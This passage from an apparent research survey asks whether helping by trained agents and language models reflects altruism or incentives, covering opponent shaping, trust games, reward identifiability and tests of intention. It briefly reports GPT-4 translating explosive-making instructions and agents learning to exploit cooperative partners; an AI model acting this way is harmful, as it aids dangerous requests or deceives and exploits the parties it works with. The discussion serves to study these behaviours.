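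Groups of four imitators and one innovator cleaned and earned far more than groups of selfish agents. The innovator led trips to the river, and the imitators joined in. The innovator had no social preference, but if it stopped cleaning, the others did too, and it ran out of apples. Eccles and colleagues then put several copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning. Cleaning soon collapsed, because the innovator's helpfulness had depended on the incentive that the imitators created.

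The imitators' behavior appeared to depend on the innovator's in a statistical model that predicted each agent's actions from the positions of agents, waste and apples, and scored how much each agent influenced another. With the researchers' measure of niceness, innovators' influence on imitators scored 0.97, compared with about 0.3 for other pairs. With the learned measure, it scored only 0.35, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents. This is good evidence of reciprocity in the first case and weak evidence in the second. Because the model treated waste separately, the result is also some evidence that imitators did more than respond to a dirty river, although only an intervention could confirm this.

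### Steering what a partner learns

Innovators became helpful because of how imitators responded to them, but the imitators weren't aiming at this. Methods known as opponent shaping make it the goal. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known one, LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to raise its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if its partner's policy θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent looks one learning step ahead and raises

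V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Δθ₂ is the change the partner will make to improve its own return V₂, η is the partner's learning rate, and the gradient ∇ is with respect to θ₂. Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose a policy that makes its partner learn to cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin's formula implies that the agent could do this by raising its own degree of reciprocity above c/b.

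Two LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while two independent learners don't. Foerster and colleagues call this the emergence of reciprocity. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), which announced the method, describes the strategies as "self-interested yet collaborative" and says each agent shapes the others' learning to its own advantage. Both descriptions are accurate, since "reciprocity" refers to the agents' behavior and "self-interested" to what their training optimizes.

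LOLA assumes that the agent knows how its partner learns. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, dropped this assumption. Their "Reciprocator" keeps a running balance of favors:

B ← B + (partner's influence on me) − (my influence on partner)

Influence is how much an action raises or lowers the other player's expected return, compared with what that player would expect on average. At each step, the Reciprocator's extra reward is the previous balance times its own current influence on the partner. If the balance is 2, an action that raises the partner's expected return by 1.5 earns the Reciprocator 3 points. If the balance is −2, an action that lowers the partner's expected return by 1.5 also earns 3 points.

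This resembles gratitude and resentment, but Zhou and colleagues say its purpose is to change the values a partner assigns to its own actions. They add that the reward encourages this shaping and doesn't promote "cooperation for cooperation's sake". In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays each player −1 and mutual defection pays each −2, a Reciprocator and an ordinary learner scored −1.03 and −1.06, close to full cooperation.

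The Reciprocator's behavior over time is more revealing. In another version of the game, an ordinary learner began to cooperate so reliably that the Reciprocator came to expect it. Expected help counts as zero influence, so the balance shrank and the Reciprocator went back to exploiting its partner. Cooperation returned after the partner began to defect more often, and the cycle repeated. This does not seem like gratitude, since a grateful person would not stop returning favors because a friend had become dependable.

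The details of this result may depend on the software. When Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the method for *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, it passed their checks in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the released code but not with the published formula.

### One rule, two partners

Lee and colleagues had the computer search for a learning rule instead of designing one. They selected for an agent's average reward over a long series of matches, against partners that included copies of itself, ordinary learners and fixed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting rule led to very different behavior with different partners:

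| Partner | Partner's cooperation at the end | Agent's own cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Copy of itself | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The agent induced the ordinary learner to cooperate by changing its own policy from match to match. When the researchers had the agent play its final policy from the start, the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

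When Lee and colleagues paired the agent with copies of itself, it appeared to reciprocate cooperation. Its partner in the other pairing cooperated almost as often as the copies did but got very little in return. The two partners differed in how they responded to pressure, so "influence" describes this agent better than "reciprocity".

Punishment can steer a partner to a fairer result. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns both a cooperative policy and a hostile one. It adds up how far its partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would do. When the shortfall gets too large, it switches to the hostile policy for a while, then returns to the cooperative one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two learners trained with a standard algorithm, PPO, earned a total of 2 per round. A PPO learner and the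 switching agent together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6. A version of the agent that always cooperated earned 0.7 against a PPO learner, which earned 3.7.

The switching agent is reciprocal by design, and its partner cooperates because cooperating now earns it more reward. Reciprocity was less useful in a small two-player version of Cleanup, where average totals were 14 for two PPO learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the unconditional cooperator, although the ranges overlap. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is coordination.

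An agent can be reciprocal even when its designers intended it to influence its co-player. But implying that such an agent returns favors because it received them is misleading. An agent that returned favors for that reason would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner that can't retaliate, while an agent that cooperates only to influence its partner would have no reason to.

### Learning to send money

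Experiments on trust mostly use the trust game, which Joyce Berg and colleagues introduced in 1995. A sender, or trustor, can send any part of their money to a second player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to give back. If the sender sends 10, the trustee receives 30, and the sender gains if the trustee returns more than 10. If they play only once, a selfish trustee keeps everything, and a selfish sender who foresees this sends nothing. People often send money anyway, and trustees often return some.

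Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, report that artificial agents "learn to trust" in this game. Their trustee was a fixed program that returned a fraction α of what it received with probability p and otherwise returned nothing. If the sender has 10 and sends a fraction f, its expected final amount is

10(1 − f) + 10f × 3αp

The total rises with f if 3αp is above 1 and falls if it is below 1, so the sender should send everything or nothing. If the trustee returns everything half the time, 3αp is 1.5 and sending all 10 brings back 15 on average. If it returns half the money half the time, sending all 10 brings back only 7.5 on average.

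The learners could choose among eleven amounts, from nothing to everything. For each amount, they counted how often the trustee had returned something. They already had the formula for how much it would return when it did, so they only had to learn how often it would return anything. Over 20,000 trials, ten learners came to send everything in the first case and nothing in the second, as the formula predicts.

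Nobandegani and colleagues also tested trustees that returned more, and more often, when the sender sent more. With one such trustee, sending 5 left the sender with 6.9 on average, and sending 10 left it with 15. The learners came to send everything here too. They only compared expected payoffs, whereas a human sender might see a trustee that responds well to being trusted.

### When the trustee learns too

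In *Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), both players are Q-learners, and each plays both sender and returner. The agents learned to send and return at high levels when they gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) takes such results to show that trust needs no outside support, such as a reputation system.

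A simple case shows why a patient trustee returns money. Suppose the sender sends 10 every round as long as it got 15 back last time, and otherwise stops for good. The trustee can return half and keep 15 every round, or keep 30 once. Returning half is better if its discount factor γ is above one half, because

15/(1 − γ) > 30

This trustee is reliable in the way a shopkeeper who wants repeat customers is, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do in the last round.

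*Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (2026) reports that trust among Q-learners could decline through the learning process itself, even where returns were high. Agents may therefore send little because of how they learn, so low sending doesn't prove that they are suspicious.

### What a correct forecast leaves out

Suppose a slot machine takes 10 and pays out 30 half the time. Nobandegani and colleagues' learner would keep the same counts and put in all its money, just as it did with the trustee. If it trusts the trustee, it also trusts the slot machine. Some philosophers call any well-judged reliance trust, but in that sense "learned to trust" means only that the agent learned which bet pays.

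Researchers sometimes use the word "trust" to name part of an algorithm. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) describes a "trust-based" control mechanism for self-interested learners, which maintains cooperation with reciprocal partners and resists exploitative ones. The mechanism may work well, but calling a variable "trust" isn't evidence about what the agent relies on.

A forecast can still be part of trust, since people also judge others by their record. The difference is whether the sender forecasts only payments or how the trustee will act when it has a choice. Suppose two trustees have each returned 15 out of 30 in each of twenty rounds, but one was free to keep the money while a rule forced the other to return half. The experimenter then abolishes the rule and lets the sender see this. A sender that only counts payments will treat both alike. One that keeps sending to the first trustee and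 becomes cautious with the second is using the record as evidence of what a trustee does when it has a choice.

That would be a good reason to speak of trust in a modest sense. It still wouldn't show reliance on good will, because the first trustee may have returned the money to attract more. For stronger evidence, researchers could let the sender watch several trustees in final rounds, where returning money brings them nothing more. Some trustees might return money even then, while others return it just as often overall but only when more is coming. If the sender then relied on the former and not the latter, its choice would depend on more than how often trustees returned money.

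## Which tests can separate a prosocial motive from an incentive?

Farmer A waters the field of neighbor B, who wants a good harvest. A may value B's harvest or may just like green fields. Suppose A loses 1 point from the effort of watering. If B's harvest is worth 3 points to A, watering brings A 3 − 1 = 2 points. If A gets 3 points from seeing a green field and nothing from B's harvest, watering also brings A 2 points. Watching A and B, even for years, might not show which explanation is right.

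Then B moves away and C takes over the field. C makes clay bricks and wants the field dry to bake them in the sun. Suppose C loses 3 points if the field is wet. If A cares about neighbors' losses as much as their gains, watering now brings A −3 − 1 = −4 points, so A stops. If A just likes green fields, watering still brings A 2 points, so A keeps watering.

A may also have both motives. Let g be the pleasure A takes in a green field, and λ the weight A gives to a neighbor's gains and losses. Watering is then worth g + 3λ − 1 with B and g − 3λ − 1 with C. Many pairs of g and λ make watering worth 2 with B, but only g = 1.5 and λ = 0.5 also make it worth −1 with C. We can't observe what watering is worth to A, but we can estimate it from how often A waters, if we assume that A waters more often when watering is worth more.

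### Many rewards for the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior. A basic difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behavior, as *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) pointed out. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, because every policy then does equally well.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had already described a less obvious source of ambiguity, known as reward shaping. Give each situation s any number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add this to its reward:

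F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the same because, over a long run, the additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting situation, which the agent can't change.

For example, let γ = 0.9, and let the potential be 10 for a green field and 0 for a dry one. Turning the field green then brings a bonus of 9, and each later day it stays green brings a penalty of 1. Discounted to the day the field turns green, the penalties total 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, which cancels the bonus. A would therefore act the same way without the bonus and penalties, though someone who saw only the bonus might conclude that A loves making fields green.

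A bonus for progress can change behavior if there is no matching penalty for undoing that progress. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 3 extra for each step toward a goal. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so circling forever earns the most. If each step back also loses 3 extra points, the same loop loses 2 points, and riding to the goal is best.

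The potential can also depend on another agent. For example, Φ might rise with a co-player's stock of apples. The reward function then refers to the co-player at every step, but the best policy is the same as without the added term. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues note in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of shaping also leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, meaning the sets of policies from which no agent gains by switching alone. Shaping can still affect how fast agents learn. So a term about others in an agent's reward may help the agent learn without giving it a reason to help anyone.

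More observations of the same kind don't help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that if two reward functions lead to exactly the same behavior, even unlimited data on that behavior can't tell them apart. They add that this is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand. Any of them will do for predicting whether A will water B's field tomorrow, but to decide whether A is altruistic we need to know λ, which differs between them.

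Observing the agent in different environments helps. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares this to a psychologist watching a mouse in several mazes to find out what it wants. Two environments are typically enough if they differ sufficiently and the agent's choices are somewhat random, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). But *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no number of observed agents is enough when the environment includes variables they can't control. For instance, we can't learn how much A enjoys sunshine from anything A does to the field.

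### Changing the company

The brick maker changed A's company rather than the landscape. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into a method for measuring altruism. In their model, agent i has an intrinsic reward r_i, which covers what it wants for itself, and an altruism level λ_i. In a group of n agents, it acts on the reward

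R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n − 1) Σ r_k

where the sum runs over its co-players. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish. At λ = 1 it values the others' average reward as much as its own, and at λ = −1 it wants to harm them as much as it wants to benefit itself.

The researchers assume that agents more often choose actions with a higher expected return, Q, given what the others do. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how consistently the agent picks the best one. When every agent responds to the others this way, their policies form a quantal response equilibrium.

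Even if we know every agent's λ, shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous when we watch only one group. Watching a second group helps because co-players affect what an agent's actions lead to. In a kitchen, for example, an onion passed to a busy cook ends up in a soup, but one passed to an idle cook stays on the counter.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that λ can be determined exactly, and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if each agent appears in two groups that differ enough. Two groups differ enough when a matrix built from their transition probabilities has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. One extra agent can be enough to form such groups. For example, if three agents play a two-player game in the pairs AB, AC and BC, each agent appears in two groups.

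This works because other assumptions can't fully make up for a λ that is too low. If we set A's λ too low, we can still fit A's behavior with B by assuming that A has a stronger liking of its own for whatever benefits B, but that assumption gives wrong predictions when A plays with C. We could instead change our estimate of what B wants, but only as far as B's own behavior in two groups allows.

### How well the method works

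The proof assumes perfect knowledge of the agents' policies, but researchers have only a limited number of recordings. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible explanations and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Their main method first estimates which policies could have produced the recordings. It then scores each combination of intrinsic rewards and altruism levels by how close those policies come to being a good response under that combination, which has to score well in every group.

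They tested the method in randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents took turns, which made four different groups. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four. These were the errors in the estimated altruism levels, scaled so that random guessing would score 1:

| Method | Four groups | One group |
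|---|---|---|
| Estimates policies first, then rewards | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Estimates rewards directly, assuming an equilibrium | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL, an earlier method | Not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL, an earlier method | Not tested | 3.313 |

With one group, the main method made an error almost 15 times as large. The direct method did well even with one group, perhaps because Villin and Dimitrakakis had generated the recordings from equilibria, which made its assumption true. It was less reliable in four-player games, where its estimates got worse with more data.

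A second experiment used a simulated kitchen with 3,420 states, in which two of three chefs worked each shift. One chef earned reward for cooking, one for delivering and one for both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0. The researchers estimated each chef's objective from recordings of the chefs. They then trained an artificial partner on the estimates, with λ set from −8 to 8.

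When the recordings covered all three pairs of chefs, the altruism error was 0.008, compared with 0.076 for a single pair. The partner's effect on the chef it worked with was also close to that of a partner trained on the chefs' true rewards. With estimates from MAMQL, raising the partner's λ didn't make the chef better off and sometimes made the chef worse off. A partner with a high λ can still do harm if its estimate of what someone wants is wrong.

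### Fixed altruism and known preferences

The model uses one λ for each agent, whoever its co-players are. An agent that helps generous co-players and refuses to help stingy ones has no single λ, so the method would produce a compromise value. Detecting reciprocity therefore requires a different model or a separate test, such as Baker's matches against fixed partners.

The model also assumes that agents know what their co-players want. If A doesn't know that C wants a dry field, A may water it out of kindness. The method would count this as evidence that A cares little about neighbors.

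The simulated agents satisfied both assumptions, so the experiments show that the method can recover an altruism weight when there is one, but not that agents trained in Cleanup have one. Villin and Dimitrakakis used only games small enough to solve without neural networks, and Cleanup, which agents see as images, has far more states. They also say it is hard to check in practice whether two groups differ enough.

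Even if the estimate is correct, a positive λ means only that A acts as if a neighbor's reward were part of its own. A might act this way because it expects help later, in situations that the recordings don't cover.

### Retraining an agent or testing it

Two kinds of experiment are easier to run in large games. In a training ablation, researchers retrain agents with one ingredient missing and see whether they still learn the behavior. In a test-time intervention, they leave a trained agent as it is and change its situation.

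An agent can learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses the video game CoinRun, in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In one experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Agents that had trained with coins in many places went for the coin.

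A training ablation would have misled us here. Without a reward for the coin, new agents would presumably never have learned to run to the right, so the coin would have looked like the original agent's goal. In fact, the coin was needed for learning, but the trained agent didn't respond to it. The ablation in which Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity penalty has the same limitation.

An agent may change its behavior in a test-time intervention only because the new situation is unfamiliar. For example, a cleaner in Cleanup might stop working when a wall shuts its co-players out of the apple field. Researchers can check whether unfamiliarity explains this by putting a wall of the same size where it blocks nobody. If the agent stops then too, the first result is not evidence that it cares about its co-players.

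Running both kinds of experiment may still not reveal a motive. Agents that clean only when their co-players can eat may care about them, or may be feeding them to get help with the cleaning later.

### Would the agent act if the outcome were secure?

To separate these two explanations, we need a way to tell ends from means. Ward and colleagues' formal definition of intention can help. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would no longer want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

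More formally, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and U the agent's total utility. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set would do. In the first example, A gets 2 points by watering B's field. If B were sure to have the harvest anyway, an A who values it would get 3 points by staying at home, so A intends the harvest.

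The condition about smaller sets excludes side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still set the fire if her car were sure to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even if he knows the fire will do so.

The definition counts means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. So if A intends B's harvest, A may still want it only because B returns the favor after a good year. We can test for this by securing different things, assuming that B helps A whenever there is a harvest:

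| What we secure | A likes green fields | A values B's harvest | A wants B's help in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Waters | Waters | Waters |
| A full barn for B, though the field stays dry | Waters | Stops | Stops |
| B's help for A, whether or not B has a harvest | Waters | Waters | Stops |

Only an A who values the harvest itself stops watering in the second row and waters in the third. The test has to secure B's harvest without also turning the field green. Rain would do both, so A would stop watering under all three explanations.

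An agent may also have several reasons for helping. Ward and colleagues describe someone who gives to charity to help people, to look good to friends and to get a tax deduction, and who wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 points and the donation costs 7. If we guarantee the help to others whether or not the donor gives, donating still brings 8 − 7 = 1 point, so the donor still gives. If we also guarantee a second benefit, donating brings a loss, 4 − 7 = −3. So an agent that keeps helping when its beneficiary no longer needs help may still have been motivated partly by the beneficiary's welfare. To know for certain, researchers would have to guarantee every combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible in practice.

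### From reasons to behavior

The definition refers to what the agent believes and values, which we usually can't observe, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version, in which researchers fix an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behavior. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent finds the best policy in every changed situation and switches only when it gains from it.

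Many trained agents don't meet this condition. An agent that waters a field out of habit will keep watering it in the rain, whatever its original reason for learning to water. The behavioral version can also attribute intention too broadly. A thermostat turns the heating off if the room is warm for some other reason, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, but consider it more appropriate for those that behave more like rational agents.

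Ward and colleagues tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical attention.

In another case, the same test gave a dubious result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. The researchers meant the added sentence to guarantee that the user would know this whatever the model did, but it also named the explosive. More likely, the model refused because this new information alerted it to the danger.

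### Six ways to change the situation

The table below applies these ideas to a trained agent that helps others, such as a cleaner in Cleanup. The second column lists the results we would expect from an agent that cares about its co-players.

| Change | Expected result | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's own gain | Keeps helping | It helps for that gain | Habit, or a gain that nobody removed |
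| End repetition, so that this is the last round | Keeps helping | It helps to get help later, if it knows the round is the last | Habit, or not realizing that the game is ending |
| Swap the partner for a stranger | Helps the stranger too | It has only learned to work with one partner | A rule of helping anyone, whatever they need |
| Remove the beneficiary | Stops | It helps for its own gain, or acts out of habit | Hope of repayment, or confusion |
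| Reverse what the beneficiary wants | Stops, or does the opposite | It likes the result itself, such as a green field | Fear of how the beneficiary will react |
| Raise the cost above any gain it could expect | Keeps helping, up to a point | It helps for the gains that researchers have counted | Not noticing the cost |

The changes work best in combination. If an agent keeps cleaning when it gains nothing but stops when nobody else can benefit, neither habit nor self-interest in apples explains its behavior. The last-round test can then show whether the cleaning depended on the prospect of repayment.

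Each change in a test should affect only one reason for helping, but the switch to computer partners in Houser and Kurzban's experiment affected more than one. An agent may fail a test without being selfish, because it doesn't detect the change or can't act on it.

The six tests separate concern for others from incentives in the game, but not from the signal that trained the agent. An agent whose subjective reward included its co-players' apples might pass all of them. Passing would show that the agent's behavior depends on how the others are doing, which its reward formula alone can't show, but not whether the agent values their welfare as an end in itself.

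### Can a score show that an agent is forgiving?

Reading an agent's social traits from its scores would be easier than running tests like these. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Beyond the high score*, using results from a contest based on Melting Pot, a large collection of multi-agent games. The contest placed submitted agents among pre-programmed co-players in 51 scenarios that the agents hadn't seen before. Its organizers had tagged the scenarios from a set of 16 demands, such as reciprocity, teaching and forgiveness.

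Tešić and colleagues estimated seven "prosocial abilities" for each submission. In their model, the expected score in a scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a product with one factor for each ability:

expected score = Π [(1 − d_j) ρ + d_j θ_j]

Here d_j is 1 if the scenario has tag j and 0 if it doesn't. The factor is the ability θ_j when the tag is present and the "base chance" ρ when it is absent.

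An ability to forgive therefore has a narrow meaning in this model. For one submission by Team 1, θ was 0.79 for forgiveness and ρ was 0.82, so the model's predicted score is about 4% lower in a scenario with the forgiveness tag than in one with all the same tags except that one. The plausible range for θ ran from 0.65 to 0.95, so the tag may have made no difference. The estimate doesn't use any record of what the agent did after a co-player wronged it.

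The names of the abilities also depend on the tags. Teaching and sanctioning appeared in exactly the same scenarios, so the data can't separate them, and Tešić and colleagues kept only the name "teaching". Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism also appeared in the same scenarios as each other. Of the remaining tags, the researchers kept only those that went with lower scores, because they assumed that a demand makes a scenario harder.

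The profiles are more useful as a criticism of the contest, because they show that a high total score is poor evidence that an agent is cooperative. Higher-scoring submissions had a higher base chance, meaning they did well where the tags called for no cooperation, while some lower-scoring ones did better on reciprocity and following conventions. The winner was a hand-written program tailored to the individual games. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading submissions may have won largely by doing well where cooperation brought no advantage.

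Tešić and colleagues write of abilities rather than motives, which is more careful, since even a selfish agent may be able to reciprocate. But a good score in a forgiveness scenario isn't enough to show that an agent can forgive, because the agent may not have registered that a co-player defected. Researchers could check this by having one co-player defect once and then cooperate, and another keep defecting. A forgiving agent should resume cooperating with the first and become wary of the second, while an oblivious agent would treat both alike.

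## Do language models that make sacrifices for other models act from altruism?

Most of the agents in the earlier sections began by acting at random and learned to help only through training in the game. A language model first learns to predict human text, which includes stories of self-sacrifice, advice on comforting friends and textbook accounts of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Companies then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. It can therefore act kindly in a game it has never played and give reasons for its actions.

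Language models give researchers more evidence because researchers can describe a new situation in words instead of retraining an agent, and can compare a model's stated reasons with its choices. But a model trained on text about kindness may be playing a kind character, and its stated reasons may be plausible text that had no effect on its choice. So there are at least three possible explanations when a language model gives something up for another model. It may value the other's welfare (altruism), do what a character in its position would typically do (role-play), or do what seems to serve its assigned job (task incentives).

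Role-play is the hardest of these explanations to distinguish from altruism. If a model played a caring character in every situation, it would be hard to say how this differed from caring. The two explanations predict different behavior only when the model's role changes but the other model's needs stay the same.

### Trust games and dictator games

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* They gave models $10, any part of which they could send to another player, in a trust game and a dictator game. The amount sent was tripled in both games, but the recipient could return money only in the trust game. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator game, while people in an earlier study had sent $6.00 and $3.60. Xie and colleagues took the difference between the games as a sign that GPT-4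 expected a return.

By that reasoning, only about 9% of what GPT-4 sent depended on the prospect of a return, compared with 40% for people. The rest may not reflect generosity on GPT-4's part, because it was playing 53 characters, each with a name, a job and a background, and the amount varied with the character. One who strongly believed in human goodness sent all $10, while a cautious analyst sent $5.

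Xie and colleagues also had the models write out their beliefs, desires and intentions, and counted a transfer as trust only if the amount made sense given what the model had written. This helps rule out random transfers. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that such explanations don't reliably show why a model acted.

*Social Priors* (2026) used versions of both games to compare models with prosocial and antisocial training. When the models knew nothing about the other player's past behavior, both kinds sent more money than the original model, although the antisocial ones had scored lower on a questionnaire about trust. After a partner had exploited them three times, both kinds sent nothing. After a partner had exploited them ten times, the prosocial models sent $4.30 on average, which is hard to explain as hope of a return.

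### Features that change giving

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes of giving inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. In a dictator game, the model gave away 46.4% of its money by default. It gave 49.1% when one word in the prompt made its character generous, and 22.1% when that word made the character selfish.

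The researchers used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, and picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts. They combined many of these differences into a single adjustment, which they added or subtracted while the model answered a neutral prompt. Adding it raised the model's investment in a trust game from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the investment to 2.8%. The model's answers to three reasoning puzzles barely changed.

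This is the kind of causal evidence Gupta and colleagues ask for, and the effect carries over to several games. But the features came from comparing two characters, so they may control which character the model plays. To link the features to concern for the recipient, researchers could check whether they become more active when the recipient is poorer and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

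Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models that answer directly with related models that reason at length first. In their public goods game, each of four players could keep 100 points or contribute them to a pool that doubled and was split equally. Contributing therefore cost a player 50 points. These are the numbers of cooperative choices in 100 trials:

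| Models (direct / reasoning) | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Prompting GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps cut its cooperation in the public goods game from 96% to 33%. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740.

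Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to give, while techniques for reasoning come partly from competitive games such as poker. The result could also mean that models answering quickly never considered what they were giving up. The prompt set no goal, but in one trial GPT-4o listed ensuring its self-interest as its last reasoning step, so it may have decided that its task was to earn points.

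*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a "harmony game" that helps to check whether models understand what they give up. Cooperating gives a player the highest payoff whatever the partner does, so selfish and altruistic players should both cooperate. Newer reasoning models almost always did, but older models without extended reasoning were less consistent. If a model doesn't reliably cooperate when cooperating requires no sacrifice, its cooperation in a dilemma is weak evidence that it chose to give something up.

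Later studies partly support Li and Shirado. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found much more free-riding among reasoning models in a public goods game. But Affonso (2026) compared 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* and found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning ability did. Cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

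The last of the ten rounds was more revealing than the averages. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, as a selfish player might if it knew the game was about to end. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may simply not have considered that the game was ending. As in the earlier table of tests, cooperation in the last round is evidence that a model isn't hoping for repayment, but the model could still be acting out of habit or playing a role.

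### Regard for another model's welfare

Points in a matrix game may mean little to a language model. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) used more realistic work, in which models could help other models under pressure. The paper defines welfare regard, which is close to psychological altruism, as a tendency to consider whether one's actions will help or hurt a being that may have welfare, for that being's own sake and not because it is useful to others.

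They claim to have measured only apparent regard. A model may share resources to serve a larger goal, or protect another model because it avoids anything that resembles harm. No one knows whether language models have welfare, or what would be good for them if they do.

The study, which came from Anthropic and its fellows program, tested the company's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in seven settings:

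| Situation | Measure | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewing bot insults the model's subagent | Comforts the subagent | Claude, 69% | Grok, 1% |
| Another agent can't run its jobs because the model's own jobs fill the queue | Share of its own jobs given up | Grok, 34% | Gemini, 16% |
| Another agent has no capacity to run its software tests | Gives it capacity | Kimi, 98% | Claude, 36% |
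| Another agent has no money for its purchases | Gives up an item to fund them | Claude, 26% | GPT, 3% |
| One agent abuses another in a conversation that the model monitors | Steps in | Grok, 97% | GPT, 24% |
| A peer on a forum struggles with a proof | Comforts or praises the peer | Kimi, 30% | Grok, 0% |
| A user requests an experiment that may distress a model | Refuses or protects the subject | Claude, 56% | Gemini, almost never |

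Averaged over all settings, Claude showed apparent regard 38% of the time and the other models 27% to 32%. But some models behaved very differently from one setting to another. GPT gave away testing capacity in 95% of sessions and money in 3%, and Kimi's rates were 98% and 4%. In both settings, a small sacrifice would have helped the other agent a lot. The capacity for one and a half of the model's test batches could cover all 12 of the other agent's, and the money for one of the model's purchases could pay for all eight of the other agent's.

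The instructions probably explain much of this. The model with testing capacity was instructed to do whatever the situation called for, while the one with money was instructed to complete its assigned purchases. We would expect such a change if the models were responding to task incentives, but not if they had a steady concern for other agents.

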